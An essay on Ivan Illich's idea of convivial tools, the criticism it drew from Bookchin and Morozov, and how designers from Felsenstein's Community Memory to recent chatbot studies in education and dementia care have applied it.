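According to Evgeny Morozov's essay *Making It* (2014), the libertarian socialist Murray Bookchin argued that it made no sense to speak of convivial tools without looking closely at the political and social structures around them. Morozov agrees and calls Illich and his followers naive, because a designer cannot predict how those structures will weaken or redirect a tool's power. He points out that people now carry personal computers in their pockets, but companies store their data on central servers.

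Bookchin (1982), in *The Ecology of Freedom*, is harsher, calling "convivial" and similar terms "utterly vacuous adjectives" unless they go together with emancipatory social structures (p. 260), though he does not name Illich there. His best evidence is a comparison of the Iroquois and the Inca (p. 246). Both farmed with wooden hoes and lacked ploughs and wheeled vehicles, and their weaving and metalworking were very similar. But the Iroquois could recall their chiefs and decided on war by consensus, while Inca peasants did forced labour under a deified emperor. He makes a similar point about early English factories, where workers used the same machines they had used at home and the main change was that they were supervised (p. 250).

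Illich would probably have accepted much of this. He knew that societies powered mainly by human muscle had included empires fed by slave plantations (p. 29), so he did not believe that simple tools guaranteed freedom. He says that the retooling of society will "remain a pious dream unless the ideals of socialist justice prevail", and that a political process, not experts, should control tools (p. 12). This is hard to reconcile with Morozov's claim that Illich wanted to make traditional politics unnecessary.

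Because Illich defines tools broadly enough to include institutions, he could also reply that the Inca state was itself a manipulative tool, so the Inca and the Iroquois had very different tools. Bookchin comes close to this position when he describes priesthoods and bureaucracies as "institutional technics". But this reply makes Illich's theory less informative, because the claim that tools control people may then mean only that social structures do. The Marxist critic Harry Cleaver, in *Cleaver critique of Illich*, complains that Illich sometimes defines tools so broadly that the term becomes meaningless.

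Illich's claim is more informative when he applies it to particular machines, such as fast vehicles, that limit people under very different governments. Bookchin partly agrees, accepting that large-scale technology will foster an oppressively large-scale society (p. 241). He denies that small-scale technology will produce a free society, but Illich does not claim that it will.

The objection is strongest on how society would change. Illich declined to discuss political strategy and thought no existing government could restructure society along convivial lines, except possibly Mao's in China (p. 16). He admired China's "barefoot doctors", farm workers who took short medical courses and treated people near their homes, as proof that a country could suddenly transform a major institution (pp. 4–5). But an authoritarian party ran that programme, so it is a poor model for the political process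 he wanted.

### From tools to systems

Illich's 1973 argument assumes that people and their tools are separate. He writes that people either master their tools or are mastered by them (p. 21). One of his examples already casts doubt on that separation, because he says the machine needs a jet pilot only "for lack of a better computer" (p. 22). By the 1980s, Cayley recounts, Illich had stopped counting computers as tools.

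Illich explored the change from tools to systems in his later book *In the Vineyard of the Text*, according to *Ivan Illich on deschooling, conviviality, and systems*. His friend Jean Robert, who had worked with Jean-Pierre Dupuy in the 1970s to document the argument about speed limits, later wrote a book about this change and outlined it in *Introduction to The age of systems in Illich's later thinking* (Robert, 2023).

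In P2P Foundation's *Ivan Illich on the Transition Towards an Age of Systems*, Cayley writes that Illich studied how technologies affect both what people do and what they think they are. Cayley's interviews with Illich became two books, *Ivan Illich in Conversation* (1992) and *The Rivers North of the Future* (2005).

The remedy Illich proposed in 1973 relied on people to judge when a tool had grown too large. A Mexican farmer who remembered riding to market in a truck with his pig could object to losing the truck. If Illich was right about systems, this remedy becomes harder to apply, because people who have come to think of themselves as parts of a system may have no such memory to compare it with.

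## How have designers used the distinction?

In *Tools for Conviviality*, Illich offers only "negative design criteria for technological devices" (p. 18), meaning grounds for excluding a tool. He says he is not writing an engineering manual for convivial tools or institutions (p. 14). A town could use his criteria to reject a six-lane highway, but they would not help an engineer decide what to build instead. He still expected such criteria to become the main business of politics in a postindustrial society (p. 43).

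The logical gap that Mitcham sees in Illich's use of Mill's principle also affects these criteria. The statement "no highways are convivial" is equivalent to "all highways are non-convivial", but the command "do not build highways" does not imply "build something other than highways", because a town can obey it by building nothing. A designer making a convivial tool therefore has to add some positive aim, and designers have added quite different ones.

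Illich gave designers one starting point by calling for "counterfoil research", which would detect early signs that a tool was becoming destructive and devise tools that give everyone the most liberty (p. 77). He thought every tool had an optimal, a tolerable and a negative range (p. 78). But Mitcham finds that neither Illich nor his colleagues later took the analysis of how tools are built further.

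### Community Memory

The engineer Lee Felsenstein was among the first to apply the book to computers. He describes how this happened in a 1995 interview in the Computer History Association of California's *The Analytical Engine*. He had worked for Berkeley's underground press but lost faith in it, partly because any newspaper sends out the same information from a single point. When he learned to program on a computer network around 1970, he saw that people could use one to publish to each other wherever they lived.

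In 1971 he joined what became Resource One, a group in a San Francisco warehouse that wanted to give non-profit and radical organisations access to a computer. A leasing company let the group have an obsolete XDS 940 computer, which filled 24 feet of cabinets and needed 23 tons of air conditioning. The group's programmers wrote a filing system that let people index an item under any word, including words nobody had used before. They meant it for "switchboards", volunteer services that referred callers to local help and often kept their files in one person's head. But no switchboard could afford the $150 a month to rent a terminal and modem, and a librarian pointed out to the group that their system had no information in it.

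Felsenstein's group decided to let the public supply the information. In August 1973 they put a terminal in a Berkeley record shop as an electronic bulletin board, and the project became known as Community Memory. Felsenstein enclosed the noisy teletype in a foam box with a clear window and two flaps for the user's hands. Each morning the group phoned the computer across the bay, using a number they could call for free, and kept the line open all day.

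Community Memory passed most of Illich's tests for much the same reasons as the telephone. Customers needed no certificate and could post whatever they liked. But few of them could have understood the computer, and Felsenstein, the chief engineer, says he never got proper training in how it worked. *Open Collective Memory Systems*, an account of the project in the Computer History Museum's archive, describes computers as "no wiser than their users' intentions". Illich would have found this too simple, because he thought the structure of a tool affects people whatever they intend.

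Felsenstein began to think about that structure after an accident. In January 1974 the group moved the terminal to another shop and leased a model with a screen. A service technician dropped the keyboard's circuit board, knocking the top off a chip, and told a worried onlooker that it still worked. Felsenstein stopped believing in maintenance contracts. His colleague Efrem Lipkin wanted to armour the equipment to keep everybody out, but Felsenstein wanted people to be able to get inside it.

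### The Tom Swift Terminal

Felsenstein's father had recently sent him *Tools for Conviviality*. Twenty years later, Felsenstein remembered Illich's story of the unschooled radio repairmen. Illich tells it in *Deschooling Society*, so Felsenstein may have confused the two books. He was more interested in the radio itself than in the repairmen's lack of schooling. A mistake while tinkering might overheat a tube, but the tube would usually survive and give some warning, so people could learn by trying things. He concluded that a computer in a public place could last only if "it grew a computer club around itself".

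Felsenstein admits in the interview that computers of the time were less forgiving than tube radios, but he saw signs that people wanted to try. In September 1973 the magazine *Radio-Electronics* described the TV Typewriter, a device that displayed characters on an ordinary television and required about $100 in parts. Ten thousand readers paid two dollars each for the plans. Felsenstein took this as proof that a convivial technology was emerging. That is a generous reading, since he also says the device was very hard to build. His friend Bob Marsh never really got an improved version to work, although he learned electronics from the attempt.

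In *The Tom Swift Terminal*, subtitled "A Convivial Cybernetic Device", Felsenstein (1974) set out his alternative. He argued that the more complex a device is, the less useful it is to society, so designers should keep devices simple and open-ended. This goes further than Illich, who thought even an advanced technology could be convivial. Felsenstein expected users to probe inside the equipment and wanted designers to make this safe for both the person and the machine.

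Felsenstein's design combined the TV Typewriter's video output with 1,024 bytes of memory, enough for a page of text. The TV Typewriter stored characters in a fixed sequence and blanked the screen at the end of each page, so a user could easily miss what came next. His discussion group had decided to build around random-access memory, which lets a circuit read or change any character directly. With this memory at the centre, an owner could start with a keyboard and screen and plug in more boards later, including one that would turn the terminal into a computer.

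Felsenstein sold the plans to local hobbyists, but nobody had assembled the terminal by 1975. That April Marsh co-founded Processor Technology to make expansion boards for the Altair, an early kit computer, and asked Felsenstein to adapt the design. The new board let the computer and the display use different parts of the memory at the same time. As Fire in the Valley's *Nostalgia for the Future* recounts, Marsh also drew on their discussions of the terminal that summer when he planned an "intelligent terminal" kit with an editor from *Popular Electronics*. The design therefore had some influence on early personal computers, but nobody tested it as Felsenstein intended, with a shop's ordinary customers keeping a public machine running.

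The telephone, which Illich considered convivial, would fail Felsenstein's standard, because callers cannot repair or extend the network and rarely understand it. The computer scientists Quinton and Stefani (2026), in *Conviviality for Digital Degrowth*, find Illich's view puzzling, since the telephone system of the 1970s was closed, whereas anyone can build new services on the Internet, often with open-source software. They ask whether Illich was wrong or whether a closed system can be convivial if it provides one simple service. The second answer seems better. Callers decide what to say on the telephone, so they lose little by being unable to alter the system. A computer program determines much more of what its users can do, so being able to change it matters more.

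### Software that people can change

Valentina Borremans, Illich's colleague at CIDOC, stayed closest to his refusal to give instructions. Mitcham mentions her 112-page *Guide to Convivial Tools* from the late 1970s, which pointed readers to relevant literature, including all of Illich's books up to then. Readers could look up what they needed but had to do the designing themselves.

Gerhard Fischer and Andreas Lemke gave programmers a more definite aim in 1987. According to bleu255's *Convivial Computing*, they wanted people to be able to control a program on several levels without being required to. They proposed "soft software", made of simple modules that users can select, combine and alter, so the designer doesn't have to foresee every purpose. This preserves Illich's condition that people can use a tool as seldom as they like, and it suits people who do not share Felsenstein's taste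 for tinkering. But Fischer and Lemke do not mention Illich's concern for the environment. Adaptable software can also be compulsory, as when an employer requires everyone to use it.

Kell (2020), in *Convivial Design Heuristics for Software Systems*, brings back Illich's concern with domination. He thinks programmers too often build closed systems and expect everyone to work inside them. Many web applications, for instance, include their own text editor, which users can almost never replace with one they prefer. He wants programmers to link to things outside their system wherever possible instead of rebuilding them inside it.

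Kell takes another example from systemd, software that starts and manages other programs on many Linux computers. Its developers had to decide which usernames to accept, such as whether to allow digits. They chose a narrow set that would work everywhere, which made their software easier to move between systems but caused trouble for anyone whose computer already had usernames outside that set. Kell wants software that adapts to such differences, although he concedes that this usually means more work for programmers.

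Kell also applies Illich's two watersheds to open-source projects. A project needs enough contributors and activity to survive. Beyond a certain point, he suggests, a larger team and faster changes make the code harder for any one person to understand or customise. Companies have most often taken over projects that need a huge team just to keep up. The legal right to copy and change a program is then worth little to an individual, and Kell considers "you're free to fork the code" an evasion of responsibility when it comes from a dominant project.

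Kell calls his principles preliminary and offers no proof that growing systems reduce what individuals can do. Most of his advice also concerns freedom for programmers. People who cannot program benefit only if others use that freedom on their behalf, which falls short of a tool that anybody can easily use.

### Vetter's matrix

Andrea Vetter developed her Matrix of Convivial Technology (2018) for the degrowth movement, which wants rich societies to produce and consume less. She studied German groups that were making things such as open-source cargo bikes and composting toilets, and summed up their values and design criteria. P2P Foundation's *Matrix of Convivial Technology* lists her five dimensions:

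- relatedness, or what a technology does to relations between people
- adaptability, or how far people can change it and combine it with other things
- accessibility, or who is able to build and use it
- bio-interaction, or how it affects living things
- appropriateness, or whether the effort and materials suit the result and the place.

Vetter considers each of the five dimensions at four levels of a technology's life cycle: material, production, use and infrastructure. This gives 20 fields. Illich's tests on page 22 deal almost entirely with use.

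A composting toilet does fairly well on Illich's tests, since anybody can use one without a certificate. So does a flush toilet, and Illich even put sewers at the far left of his institutional spectrum. Vetter's dimensions favor the composting toilet. The flush toilet does worse on bio-interaction because it typically uses drinking water to carry away nutrients that a composting toilet can return to the soil. It also depends on a network of pipes and treatment works that its users cannot build or alter. The results of Illich's tests and Vetter's dimensions therefore differ much more for the sewer than for the composting toilet.

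The matrix does not settle which toilet a town should choose. Someone has to empty a composting toilet and manage the compost safely, which is harder in a block of flats than on a farm. A sewer spares frail people this work. Vetter's dimension of appropriateness allows for these differences. But she derived her dimensions from groups that were already building things like composting toilets, so their products would be expected to do well on them.

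Illich treated biological degradation as one of five threats to a convivial society, along with radical monopoly, overprogramming, the concentration of power, and obsolescence. Vetter considers damage to living things when judging each tool, which can change the result. An electric cargo bike, for example, is easy enough to use to satisfy Illich, but its battery raises questions about mining that his tests of use don't cover.

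### Chatbots

In *Digital technologies*, Guenot and Vetter (2022) observed that degrowth authors had written surprisingly little about technology. Since then, several writers have applied Illich's distinction to AI systems that converse or produce text, and have reached different conclusions.

A chatbot seems convivial because people can ask it for almost anything in ordinary language, without training. Brake, in *The Anti-conviviality of Generative AI*, considers the argument that such systems democratise creativity and expertise, but declines to call them convivial. Quinton and Stefani find all five of Illich's threats in digital technology as a whole. They argue that AI is adding to its rising demand for energy, and that the spread of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, gives more power to the companies that control digital infrastructure. These objections are about the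 industry behind chatbots, so they could be correct even if chatbots are convivial for the people who use them.

An experiment at the University of Tyumen in Russia shows how much the conditions of use matter. From 2022 its School of Advanced Studies was short of international teachers who could work in English. In 2024 it ran ten courses with "course personas", chatbots that drew on each course's literature and took over some of the teachers' work. When no expert was in the room, a mediator, often a senior student, organised the class. In *Convivial or Manipulative Tools?*, Shipovalova and Filatova (2026) analysed interviews with 20 of the students.

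Many students felt the school had forced the chatbots on them. One compared using them to "talking to a wall", and students rated the chatbots' answers well below a teacher's even when the two were virtually identical. Another said her class had bonded over their dislike of the bot and read the texts closely so they could hold a discussion without it. Yet most students chose to use language models to find sources or edit their writing, and nearly all of those students felt positive or neutral about it. Students also responded well when they could build chatbots of historical figures themselves.

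Shipovalova and Filatova conclude that language models can be manipulative when a university imposes them and convivial when students take them up voluntarily and with some thought. This fits Illich's condition that no one should be obliged to use a tool. But the students in the experimental courses had also lost much of their contact with professors, and many believed that teaching was a professor's job. The interviews cannot separate resentment at having to use the models from disappointment at losing a teacher. Shipovalova and Filatova also acknowledge that one of the researchers helped design the experiment. Most of the voluntary use was to save time on dull tasks, rather than for the creative activity Illich hoped for.

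Calvo and Peters (2025), in *Convivial Conversational Agents*, use dementia care to argue for designing conversational agents well. Almost a million people in the United Kingdom live with dementia. Providing one case officer for every 40 patients would take 25,000 officers, and Calvo and Peters doubt that the country could pay for that many or even find them. Conversational agents could carry out regular check-ups or help families with equipment in the home. They could also displace conversations between patients and the people who care for them, and a health service that only counts contacts would not notice. Calvo and Peters therefore want designers to study the effect on couples and families as well as on individual users. They cite a set of voice-assistant exercises for people with early dementia and their carers to do together, which patients, carers and specialists helped to design.

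They suggest starting to measure conviviality with questionnaires from self-determination theory, a theory of motivation that counts autonomy and relatedness among people's basic psychological needs. They recognise that these questionnaires record only what individuals report, and that measuring conviviality in groups would need additional methods. A more serious difficulty is that the theory defines autonomy as willingness. Illich's manipulative institutions work largely by making people want what they provide, so a patient who depends on an agent might use it willingly and score high on autonomy.

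Quinton and Stefani propose a stricter requirement for software that organises office work. People should be able to interrupt it, undo what it has done, and disconnect it without harm to the workers or the people they serve. In dementia care, the same requirement would mean that a family could switch off the agent and still get help from a nurse.
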